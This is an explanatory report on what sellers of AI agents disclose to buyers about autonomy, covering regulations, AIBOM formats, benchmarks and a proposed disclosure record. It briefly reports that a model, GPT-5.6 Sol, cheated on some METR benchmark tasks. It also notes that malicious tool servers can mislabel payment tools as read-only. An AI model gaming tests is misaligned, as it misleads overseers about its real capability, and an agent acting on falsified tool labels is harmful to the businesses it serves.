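Organisations that already paid for ChatGPT Enterprise received dots as a new feature, without choosing a new product. OpenAI changed what dots could do, or who could use them, several times in the nine weeks after launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Launch; administrators of Enterprise accounts can switch on a trial |
| 3 November | Dots can also run on a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra |
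| 4 November | A preview starts for Enterprise, education and healthcare customers, with dots off unless an administrator allows them |
| 18 November | Dots become available to those customers' staff unless an administrator opts out |
| 2 December | Dots open to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan and can sign in to websites with stored passwords |

The switch on 18 November did not create any agents by itself, because each employee still had to set up a dot. Employees who did could connect it to work apps and let it carry out billed tasks in the background. Digital Matters also warns that an employee with two roles in the system may get access through one even if the administrator has blocked dots in the other. OpenAI had published no prices for Enterprise customers by 6 November, 12 days before charges were due to begin. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*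 confirmed that dots were on by default in Enterprise accounts.

Buyers need to hear about updates as well as launches, because an update can add abilities such as signing in to websites. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that this ability arrived alongside wider access to Wallet, which US subscribers can use to make purchases they approve. A company that checked in October which apps its staff's dots could reach would now also have to ask which passwords its staff have stored.

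HubSpot added agents to its existing platform in a similar way. SiliconANGLE's *HubSpot unveils new AI agents and AI-powered workspace features for enterprise teams* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company introduced an agent that maintains help articles and improved three others, including the one that answers customers. Enterprise AI World's *HubSpot Releases Multiple Breeze Agents to Help SMBs Grow and Scale* describes the four as "embedded directly into HubSpot". Customers could therefore find an agent beside their records without looking for one, though they still had to set it up.

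Products in the Agent Index commonly gain autonomous capabilities after release. Companies released or substantially upgraded 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 and 2025, and ChatGPT and Perplexity, both from 2022, gained the ability to act only later. Staufer and colleagues point out that the same ChatGPT window can now answer a question (autonomy level L1) or carry out a task on the web (L4), so users may not expect a request to have real consequences.

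The helpdesk update went further than OpenAI or HubSpot did in these cases, because it changed an agent that was already in use and required no setup. A customer could still miss a milder change, such as the dots launch. If an organisation had reviewed ChatGPT Enterprise in summer 2026 and, like the universities, planned to look again only at renewal, it would have had two weeks in November to notice the preview and opt out.

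## What current rules require sellers to say about autonomy

Very little current law requires the seller of an AI agent to tell customers how far the product acts without human involvement. Governments have issued many rules and guides on AI transparency, but one of them would have helped the retailer with the helpdesk assistant only if it covered autonomy, was mandatory for the seller, and ensured that the information reached the buyer. None of the instruments described here does all three for an ordinary business product. An article of the European Union's AI Act comes closest, but it covers only high-risk systems and applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

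### The G7's list of AI components

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) to the models and datasets inside an AI system. A working group of cyber-security agencies from the G7 countries outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which sets out 50 elements in seven clusters. These supplement the ordinary SBOM, which an AI product still needs. The last column below shows what a seller might enter for the helpdesk assistant.

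| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Possible entry for the helpdesk assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: its author, date, signature and format | The seller's name and the date of the last change |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system: its parts, version, data flows and intended application area | A data flow between the assistant and the billing system |
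| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, version, training, capabilities and limitations | The rented language model and its version number |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data | Old customer emails that the seller used to adjust the model |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system | The libraries the assistant depends on |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certificates and known flaws | A filter for hidden instructions in emails |
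| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and measures of daily operation | The share of time the service is available |

After the helpdesk update, the seller would enter a new version number and date. It might also list the data flow with the billing system as two-way instead of one-way, because the assistant already read payment dates from that system and now also sends refund orders to it. A specialist who compared the old and new records could ask what the assistant was sending. But no element covers the fact that an incoming email triggers a refund, or that no employee has to approve it.

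The list is also unclear about tools, the part of an agent that matters most to a buyer. Its infrastructure examples include "tools used by the AI system" alongside firmware and package managers. A seller could list the refund function there, or could reasonably read the phrase as covering only the software that keeps the system running.

The group considered autonomy but decided against making it a separate element. It says "the level of decision making or autonomy of an AI system" may become more relevant as agents develop, and accepts that this information could help in judging how much damage an attacker might do by taking over the system. Its only explanation for the decision is that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

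That explanation is about which rules should cover autonomy, not whether buyers need to know about it. Jurisdictions also differ over personal data and copyright, but the list still has an element for whether a dataset contains personal data or copyrighted material. A more practical objection, which the group doesn't raise, is that the level of autonomy depends on how each buyer configures the product. But the seller knows which levels the product allows and which setting switches between them.

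The G7 list also does little to get information to the customer. The group calls its elements "not mandatory" and leaves the details of implementation to others, so a seller could record all 50 without showing them to anyone. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the list could still help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act and other laws. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the G7 document to change as the technology does, so a later version could add autonomy.

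### A proposal to make AI bills of materials compulsory

A month after the G7 list came out, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) criticised it in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and proposed a way to move from voluntary lists to compulsory ones. The memo draws heavily on Friedman's experience leading the US government's work on SBOMs at NTIA and later at CISA.

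Friedman and Leiserson first object that the G7 agencies' list can hardly serve as a minimum when nobody has to follow it. This is the weakest of their criticisms, because NTIA's 2021 list did not bind sellers by itself either. NTIA's list carried weight because an executive order backed it and because companies, researchers and officials had developed it together. Friedman and Leiserson also credit this collaboration, and complain that the G7 agencies did not develop their list in a similar way.

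Friedman and Leiserson's stronger objection is that some of the required content, such as "security controls", is so open-ended that two sellers could give answers no one can compare. One might write "encryption" and another might attach 20 pages, and a buyer's software could do nothing useful with either. They think some fields need a standards process before companies can fill them in consistently. An autonomy field would have the same problem unless it specified its scale.

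Friedman and Leiserson suggest 21 fields for a first version, 12 on datasets and nine on models. Most cover basic facts such as name, version, supplier and licence, but some cover the harder question of where the data came from. They expect gaps, because many of the largest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret. They would keep those fields anyway and have the seller record each gap as a "known unknown". None of the 21 fields covers an agent's tools, triggers or approval rules. Under the memo, the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) would cover the software that connects an agent to its tools.

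Friedman and Leiserson recommend pursuing two routes to adopting an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) at once. In the first, a neutral non-profit would convene model developers, sellers, buyers and researchers to agree on its minimum contents. The second is a model law that gives an official 540 days to finalise the minimum contents, then 180 days to order a change in purchasing rules so that contracts for AI systems include an AIBOM. Buyers would wait about two years under this timetable, while products such as OpenAI's dots change within weeks.

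On the buyer's side, contracts or regulations could start sooner by requiring each seller to know what is in its product and to answer questions about it. The payment-card industry already requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of their custom software and its components. A buyer of an AI system could ask whether a newly discovered flaw affects it, or whether it contains anything from a particular source. A European company might, for instance, want an assurance that all the training data was collected under a privacy regime.

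The draft contract wording for buyers requires an inventory of all components "incorporated into or configured as part of" the AI system, including tools and services. This comes closer to describing the actions an agent can take than any of the 21 fields. But the seller keeps the inventory, and buyers learn only what they think to ask about.

Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a scheme requiring only internal records would rely on the seller's attestation that the records exist and are adequate. They also doubt that vague requirements would push sellers to collect the data. In the long term, they want users to receive the information directly.

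Friedman and Leiserson also admit that an AIBOM "cannot fully capture the state or behavior of that system" at a particular moment. An agent may fetch outside data and call tools through a connection standard such as the Model Context Protocol. Some systems start temporary agents that act with delegated authority and shut down when the task is done. Friedman and Leiserson consider methods for overseeing such systems at runtime too immature to require of everyone.

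This is a good reason not to demand a complete account of what an agent will do, but a weaker reason to omit settings chosen before it starts work, such as the helpdesk assistant's email trigger and approval setting.

### Instructions for high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. It regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside most agents, according to their capabilities.

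For high-risk systems, the seller has to inform the buyer directly. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the current wording. The system must come with instructions for use that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses it. The instructions have to cover:

- the system's intended purpose, capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and the known or foreseeable risks
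- the measures that let people oversee it
- any changes that the seller had already planned when the system went through its first conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements
- maintenance, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose the helpdesk seller also offers an agent that sorts job applications and rejects the weakest ones by email, with a setting that holds rejections until a recruiter approves them. The second item would require the seller to describe this setting. The article does not expressly require the seller to say that the setting is off by default, although a buyer could argue that instructions without this fact are neither complete nor clear.

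The article also does not require the seller to state the system's level of autonomy or list its actions. The detailed points under "capabilities" mostly concern performance, such as accuracy or results for particular groups of people. The omission is odd, because autonomy matters elsewhere in the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with varying levels of autonomy, and Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's level. The seller therefore has to consider the level when designing those measures, but can describe them to the buyer without disclosing the level.

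The article would only partly cover an update like the one to the helpdesk assistant. The original instructions would have to mention the update only if the seller had planned it before the first assessment. A seller that thought of it later would still have trouble defending the old instructions as correct if it kept sending them out, so the article gives it some reason to revise them.

These requirements probably would not apply to the helpdesk assistant, because answering complaints and paying refunds are not on the high-risk list. But since August 2026, another part of the Act has given people who deal directly with an AI system the right to know that they are doing so, unless it is obvious. The retailer's customers would therefore be told that software was handling their complaints, but the retailer might not know that the software could pay refunds.

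Even for high-risk systems, Article 13 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the law firm Cooley says took effect on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

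The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the Act's official standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The delay leaves time for a standard to specify what sellers must tell buyers about an agent's triggers and approval settings, without any change to the Act.

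### What model developers must tell sellers

The Act's duties for model developers applied earlier, from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under the Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must prepare documentation, and keep it up to date, for companies that plan to build its model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

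The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its size, its licence and information about its training data. The item closest to autonomy covers how the model interacts, or can interact, with external hardware or software. For the helpdesk assistant, the model's developer might state that the model can send requests to other programs, but the developer would know nothing about refunds.

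The documentation required by Article 53 goes to the seller, and the article doesn't require the seller to pass any of it on. A retailer would receive it if it built its own assistant on a rented model, but not if it bought a finished product. The duty still helps the buyer of a finished product a little, because a seller that knows more about the model has less excuse for vague answers.

The article lets developers protect trade secrets, but doesn't define how much they can withhold for that reason. It also exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risks", a category for the most capable models. A seller that builds on a smaller open model can therefore examine the model, but has no right to an explanation of what it can do.

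Annex XII would be fairly easy to extend to agents, because Article 53 lets the Commission amend it in response to technical developments through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. For example, the Commission could require developers to tell sellers whether the model was trained to use tools and how it behaved when tested with them. Requiring sellers to pass this information on to buyers would still take a separate rule.

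### United States: purchasing rules for federal agencies

US federal rules work mainly through the government's own contracts, as they did for software attestations. Two OMB memoranda cover how agencies buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, calls for contracts that require sellers to give notice before adding new AI features to a product the agency already has. That would have been the right time to warn the retailer about the helpdesk update, although a notice of "new AI features" alone would not have mentioned refunds.

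M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum on large language models, requires agencies to obtain at least the seller's acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report bad output, and a model, system or data card. Its purpose is to ensure that models give truthful and politically neutral answers. An agency could receive all of these materials and still not know which actions the product can take without approval.

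The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has gone further with its own clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for contracts for AI capabilities in general. By June the agency had narrowed the title to the safeguarding of data within systems based on large language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, "agentic" systems and office tools in which a language model is a material feature, if they handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

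The part of the GSA policy most relevant to autonomy is a duty to report changes. A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the output less accurate or truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

Suppose a federal agency used the helpdesk assistant to answer questions about benefits, and an update allowed it to make payments. The seller could argue that it didn't have to report the update, because it had added a feature and left every guardrail in place. If the old version had been able to make payments but held each one for approval, and the new version did not, the seller would have weakened a constraint and would have to report it. A duty to report any new action, or any action that no longer needs approval, would avoid this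 dispute.

The clause gives agencies other powers that a private buyer seldom has. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include what an agent does without approval. It can also suspend use of the model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension could last only until the seller had fixed the performance problem. If compliance depends on how the agency sets up the product, the seller must supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to set it up that way. This requirement comes close to the conditional statement the retailer needed, but it covers only matters the clause regulates, most of which concern data.

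Model developers may fall outside the clause. According to Will, its requirements pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, a limit in line with what the chip company Nvidia had argued for. The requirements therefore apply to a developer if the seller sends each request to the developer's servers, but the developer may have no duty to disclose anything if the seller runs a copy of the model on its own machines.

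The clause could also be short-lived. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing regulations that it can use at once and withdraw later. A formal rulemaking is to follow, but it has no date. This kind of duty can end quickly, as the attestation requirement did when OMB withdrew it.

### State laws in the United States

A few state laws apply to sales to private buyers, though none of those described here focuses on what an agent can do by itself. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would have required developers of high-risk systems to give business customers documentation on a system's purpose, known limitations and evaluation, and on how a person should monitor it when it helps to make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Like the EU's Article 13, this addresses autonomy indirectly, through human oversight, and it would probably not have applied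 to refunds. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model. The report covers intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Any buyer can read the report, but it describes the model before a seller has attached tools to it. The law also addresses harms far larger than money lost on mistaken refunds.

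### Guidance in the UK, Australia and Singapore

The UK government's purchasing note PPN 017 gives public bodies optional questions to ask companies bidding for contracts, including whether the product or service uses AI and how. The truthful answer to whether the helpdesk assistant uses AI would have been "yes" both before and after the update. A good description of how it uses AI might have revealed more, but the buyer would have to ask for a new one after each change.

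Australia's model clauses give government buyers ready-made contract terms on AI, including some that require a seller to disclose its use of AI in providing a service. The clauses bind a seller once they are in a signed contract, and agencies can adapt them. A private company could also copy them if it had the bargaining power to make the seller accept them.

Singapore's framework for agents deals with autonomy directly. IMDA advises organisations to limit the actions an agent can take, decide which steps need human approval, and tell users what the agent can do. But the framework is voluntary and mostly helps organisations manage agents whose abilities they already know. A retailer that followed it carefully would still have to learn the agent's abilities from the seller.

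### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Does it reach the buyer? | Does it cover autonomy? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements for AI | Only if the seller shares the record | No separate element; data flows give hints | No |
| Friedman and Leiserson's proposal | At first only through answers to questions; later through an AIBOM | No; the seller's internal inventory would list tools | No, it is a proposal |
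| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes | Partly, through human oversight measures | From December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems only |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | No, it reaches companies that build on the model | No; they cover how the model interacts with other software | Yes, since August 2025, with an open-source exemption |
| OMB memoranda M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Federal agencies only | No; M-25-22 calls for notice of new AI features | On agencies; on sellers only through contracts |
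| GSA contract clause | Federal buyers only | Partly, when a change weakens behavioural constraints | Yes, in contracts that include it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, developers publish the reports | Not for the finished agent | Yes, for developers of the most powerful models |
| UK note PPN 017 | Public bodies that ask | No; it covers whether and how a product uses AI | The questions are optional |
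| Australia's model clauses | Government buyers that use them | Not as a level; they cover the use of AI | Once in a signed contract |
| Singapore's framework for agents | It requires no document from the seller | Yes | No |

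## What an AI agent disclosure would have to contain

The buyer of an AI agent has to decide whether to use it, which accounts to give it, and which of its actions an employee should approve. A disclosure needs a field only if the answer could change one of those decisions or help the buyer notice when something has gone wrong. The ten fields below meet that test.

| Field | What goes in it | What the buyer decides with it | Who supplies it |
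|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Product version, model, model version and settings | Whether earlier reviews and tests still apply | Seller |
| Actions | Everything the agent can do, with reading and writing separated and irreversible actions marked | Whether the product suits the job | Seller |
| Authority | The permissions the agent needs, those it requests and those it has | Which account to create, and with what limits | Seller for the first two, buyer for the last |
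| Triggers | What starts the agent | Whether outsiders can set it off | Seller; buyer for triggers it adds |
| Approvals | Which actions wait for a person, and the setting that controls this | Which approvals to switch on, and who will give them | Seller; buyer for its own settings |
| Longest run without a person | Limits on time, steps and spending | How often someone has to check | Seller; buyer for limits it sets |
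| Other agents | Which agents it can call, and what access it passes on | Whether to review another supplier | Seller; buyer for agents it connects |
| Stop controls and logs | How to stop the agent, how fast that works, and what the logs keep | Whether it could contain and reconstruct a mistake | Seller |
| Tested performance | Results on a described task | Which work the agent may do unchecked | Seller |
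| Known failures | Mistakes and successful attacks the seller knows of | Which work to keep away from the agent | Seller |

### Actions, permissions and approvals

Bristows advises customers to define in the contract what a system can do, not only what it can access, and to require stronger authorisation for actions with more serious consequences. Separating read from write permissions is a start. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample record for a file-handling tool that may read from one folder and write only to another. But write permission covers both saving a draft and paying a refund. The retailer can restore an amended address if the log keeps the old one, but it can recover a mistaken refund only by asking the customer to return it. The list should therefore mark actions the buyer cannot undo by itself.

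Some agents, such as those that operate a web browser, have no finite list of actions. An honest seller would state that such an agent's actions are unlimited except for those the seller blocks, and would list the blocked actions.

The authority field is most useful when the permissions an agent needs differ from those it requests. In its first version, the helpdesk assistant only needed to read the billing system. If its setup guide specified "a standard account", and a standard account could also make payments, the field would have shown the mismatch months before the update. The buyer could then have restricted the account without affecting how the assistant worked, because it did not yet use the extra permission.

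An approval field has to include the setting's name, its default and what happens when nobody answers a request. A buyer can safely leave an agent running over a weekend if it cancels unanswered requests, but not if it goes ahead after an hour. The disclosure needs similar detail about the stop control. Bristows recommends agreeing how quickly a suspension must take effect, and the buyer also needs to know whether the agent finishes a half-completed job before stopping.

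Sellers may be uncomfortable filling in the log field. In *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), Dutta and Moharir propose a record for agents and fill it in for 13 open-source products. They score each product out of 100 on how well its logs and change records would let someone reconstruct an incident. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6, while agents that answer questions from a collection of documents averaged 21.0.

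Every field should accept four kinds of answer: a value, "none", "unknown" and "withheld". A seller that has never tested its product against hostile emails can then say so, and a buyer will not mistake the gap for a passed test. Dutta and Moharir's format also lets sellers mark fields as unknown or not applicable, because they expect that a format requiring sellers to disclose confidential prompts in full would fail.

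### Why autonomy needs three values

A single autonomy level can mislead a buyer even when it is correct, so the record should give the maximum level the product can reach, the level the seller ships it at, and the level this buyer runs it at.

If sellers reported only the maximum autonomy level, many business agents would be listed at L5 (the user only observes), and buyers could not tell a product that starts there from one that reaches it only after an administrator changes several settings. Reporting only the default level would hide how much autonomy a product can reach. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, ask for approval by default but can run without it once a customer attaches them to a trigger. The configured level describes the actual installation, but it does not exist before the purchase and can change whenever someone edits a setting.

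The seller can supply the maximum and default levels, since it wrote the program and chose the default settings. The buyer is responsible for the configured level but shouldn't have to work it out by hand. The product already stores its settings, so the seller can build a page that displays the current level and the settings behind it. For an agent that each employee sets up individually, such as an OpenAI dot, that page would have to show the highest level in use across the company.

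The levels also differ between actions. An assistant may look up orders with nobody watching but wait for approval before each refund. The detailed part of the record should give the three values for every action that changes something, and the headline figure should be the highest of them.

### Ways to grade autonomy

One way to find the maximum is to analyse the agent's code without running it. *AgentFlow* (2026) proposes doing this by building a graph of how the program's parts depend on each other. A record based on such a graph would show which agents can call which tools, what those tools can reach, and which guards protect high-impact actions. For the updated helpdesk assistant, it would show a path from an incoming email to the refund function, with an approval check that a setting can bypass. This method can find paths that nobody has used yet, but it can miss tools that a customer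 connects later. Buyers can rarely apply it because the seller keeps the code.

Logs record how the agent is used. From them, a retailer could calculate the share of refunds that no employee approved, or how long employees spend on each approval. If a clerk approves 200 refunds at two seconds each, the assistant is configured at L4 but operates close to L5. But logs exist only after the agent has been running, and another customer's figures may reflect very different settings, so logs are more useful for checking the configured level than for deciding whether to buy.

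The certificate of maximum autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed would save buyers from doing either analysis. It would suit a product that changes once a year better than one that gains tools every few weeks.

A single grade that combines all the fields is unreliable. Dutta and Moharir calculate a risk score from six inputs, including autonomy, the most dangerous tool and the sensitivity of the data. When they scored the 13 products again with a second formula, the two rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", in only 46% of cases. Seven of the 13 products combined high autonomy with powerful tools, yet only one received the label "high" from the main formula. They recommend using the score to decide which products to review first, not to certify them. A buyer that sees the underlying fields can apply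 its own weights.

### Reporting performance: one try or every try

A claim that an assistant is "98% accurate" is nearly useless without a description of the test. The seller should report the task, the tools and permissions the agent had, the number of test cases, the number of runs per case, and who decided what counted as correct. It should also report both the share of runs that succeeded and the share of cases the agent got right on every run.

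Suppose the helpdesk seller tests the assistant on 200 old complaints, six times each. The assistant decides 184 of them correctly all six times, 12 of them five times and four of them three times. That makes 1,176 correct decisions out of 1,200, a single-try success rate of 98%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of how consistently models answer easy questions, gives the formula used here for the rate of being correct on every try. If an agent gets a case right in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* of those runs picked at random are all correct is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With six runs per complaint and *k* = 4, a complaint scores 1 if all six runs are correct, 5/15 (one third) if five are, and 0 if three are. The scores add up to 184 + 4 + 0 = 188 out of 200, or 94%.

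The retailer can use the single-try rate to estimate that 300 complaints a day will lead to about six wrong decisions, and then estimate what those will cost. The lower rate matters because customers can try again. If the assistant correctly refuses a particular refund request five times out of six, a customer who sends it four times has a slightly better than even chance of getting the money at least once.

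Kelly and colleagues measured how much the rates can differ. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, tested 18 models on them and ran every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed on four runs of all four questions in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter measure, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on a single try.

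These rates don't apply directly to a helpdesk. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models also had no tools, so the test covers the model and not an agent built on it. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. An assistant that handles written complaints would avoid most of those errors, but one that judges photographs of damaged goods would not.

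When a model failed, it usually failed on one version of a question and answered the other three correctly every time. A seller should therefore test several wordings of each complaint and state in the record how many it used, because testing only one can miss errors that a slightly different email would expose.

The results also depended on how much reasoning the model did before answering, a setting the seller controls and that affects its costs. At the lowest settings tested, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the stricter measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 67.6% to 35.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. A seller could make its product much less reliable without changing the model's name or version, so the first field has to include the reasoning setting.

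### Reporting the length of tasks

An agent that can handle a five-minute task may fail at one that takes a day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this limit, called the time horizon. METR, the non-profit organisation behind the measure, explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people as they complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which, according to the curve, the agent would succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

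The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 12 minutes. An agent that sometimes completes a week's work could therefore be dependable only on very short tasks.

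The 12-minute figure is illustrative rather than measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result. The simple curve is also least trustworthy in that range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI.

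METR states that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A buyer could easily misread the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. The helpdesk assistant, for example, may handle four-minute complaints all night with nobody present. The record therefore needs separate fields for the horizon, if the seller reports one, and the longest run without a person.

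Horizons have grown quickly. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend:

- METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported.
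- GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those runs are left out, and over 270 if they count as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

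METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

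Results from real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

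The horizon is useful background on the model in a disclosure, especially for a buyer who wants an agent for long software projects. It is a poor guide to how well an agent handles refunds, which take a clerk a few minutes each. The seller should give priority to results on the job it advertises and state how long a person takes to do that job.

### Formats that could carry the record

Sellers could use SPDX or CycloneDX, the two common formats for software bills of materials, which already have fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 has a field for whether a system can decide or act without human involvement, which can be set to "yes", "no" or "no assertion". The helpdesk update would have changed that answer from "no" to "yes", a change the G7's list would not have recorded because it leaves out autonomy. But the SPDX field would not have shown that the assistant now paid refunds. CycloneDX can record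 a model's test results and limitations, and the direction in which data flows between a product and outside services.

Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM is designed to extend these formats. It refers to the existing lists for components and models and adds fields for tools, permissions, autonomy, approvals, memory and logs. The researchers compared it with older formats on 16 points and gave it 14, against 1 for a software bill of materials and 2 or less for two kinds of AI bill. They chose the 16 points themselves, and most concern agents, which largely explains the gap. Their score of zero for AI bills on autonomy also looks harsh, given the SPDX field. Better evidence for the format is that they could fill it in for 13 real products of different kinds. Its ten main groups of fields still leave out what starts the agent and how well it performs, both of which the retailer needed.

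Other proposals have similar names but serve different purposes. The "Agent Bill of Materials" in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* is a concept without a working tool, and would cover everything that influences an agent's behaviour, including its instructions and the servers that provide its tools. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), Radanliev, Maple and colleagues use "agentic" for the programs that write the record. One rebuilds the software environment, another monitors changes while the software runs, and a third assesses whether a known flaw is exploitable. A follow-up, *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026), applied the approach to artificial workloads that imitated AI agents. It cut false alarms by up to 42% compared with matching component lists against flaw databases. Records that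 update themselves would help with fast-changing products, but the two Radanliev papers address flaws in components, not what a product may do with a billing account.

Agents also exchange descriptions of themselves and their tools. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes an "agent card" so other agents can find and call it. The card gives the agent's name, provider, version, skills and login method. Its "capabilities" entry covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its replies. A card could help a seller fill in the "other agents" field, but it has no standard entry for approvals or for what the agent does on its own.

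The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, comes closer. A tool can carry annotations stating whether it only reads, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The annotation about repeated calls would help the retailer, because a refund tool that pays again on every call could pay a customer twice if a network fault led to a retry. The annotation about destruction could mislead the retailer. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with purely additive ones, and a refund only adds a payment, so a developer could fairly label the tool non-destructive even though the retailer can't take the money back.

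Under the protocol, software is to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because whoever runs the server writes them. A malicious operator could label a payment tool as read-only. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording what each tool server presents to an agent, including its descriptions, risky parameters and approval steps, so that a reviewer can examine them before installation. A seller could check the annotations and then copy them into its disclosure. The annotations alone do not make the seller answerable, but the contract could make it answerable for what it discloses.

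### Which changes require a new record

A duty to update after every release would bury buyers in notices, while a duty to report only "material" changes would leave the seller to decide what is material. A list of specific changes avoids both problems. The seller should provide a new record before any release that

- adds an action, or lets the agent change something it could previously only read
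- needs or requests wider permissions
- adds a trigger
- removes an approval, weakens it or changes its default
- raises a limit on time, steps or spending
- connects the agent to another agent or a new tool server
- changes the model, its version or its reasoning setting
- gives the agent memory that lasts between tasks
- removes a log or a way to stop the agent.

The seller should also update the record when it learns of a serious failure, even if the product has not changed. Bug fixes and screen layout changes would not require a new record unless they had one of these effects.

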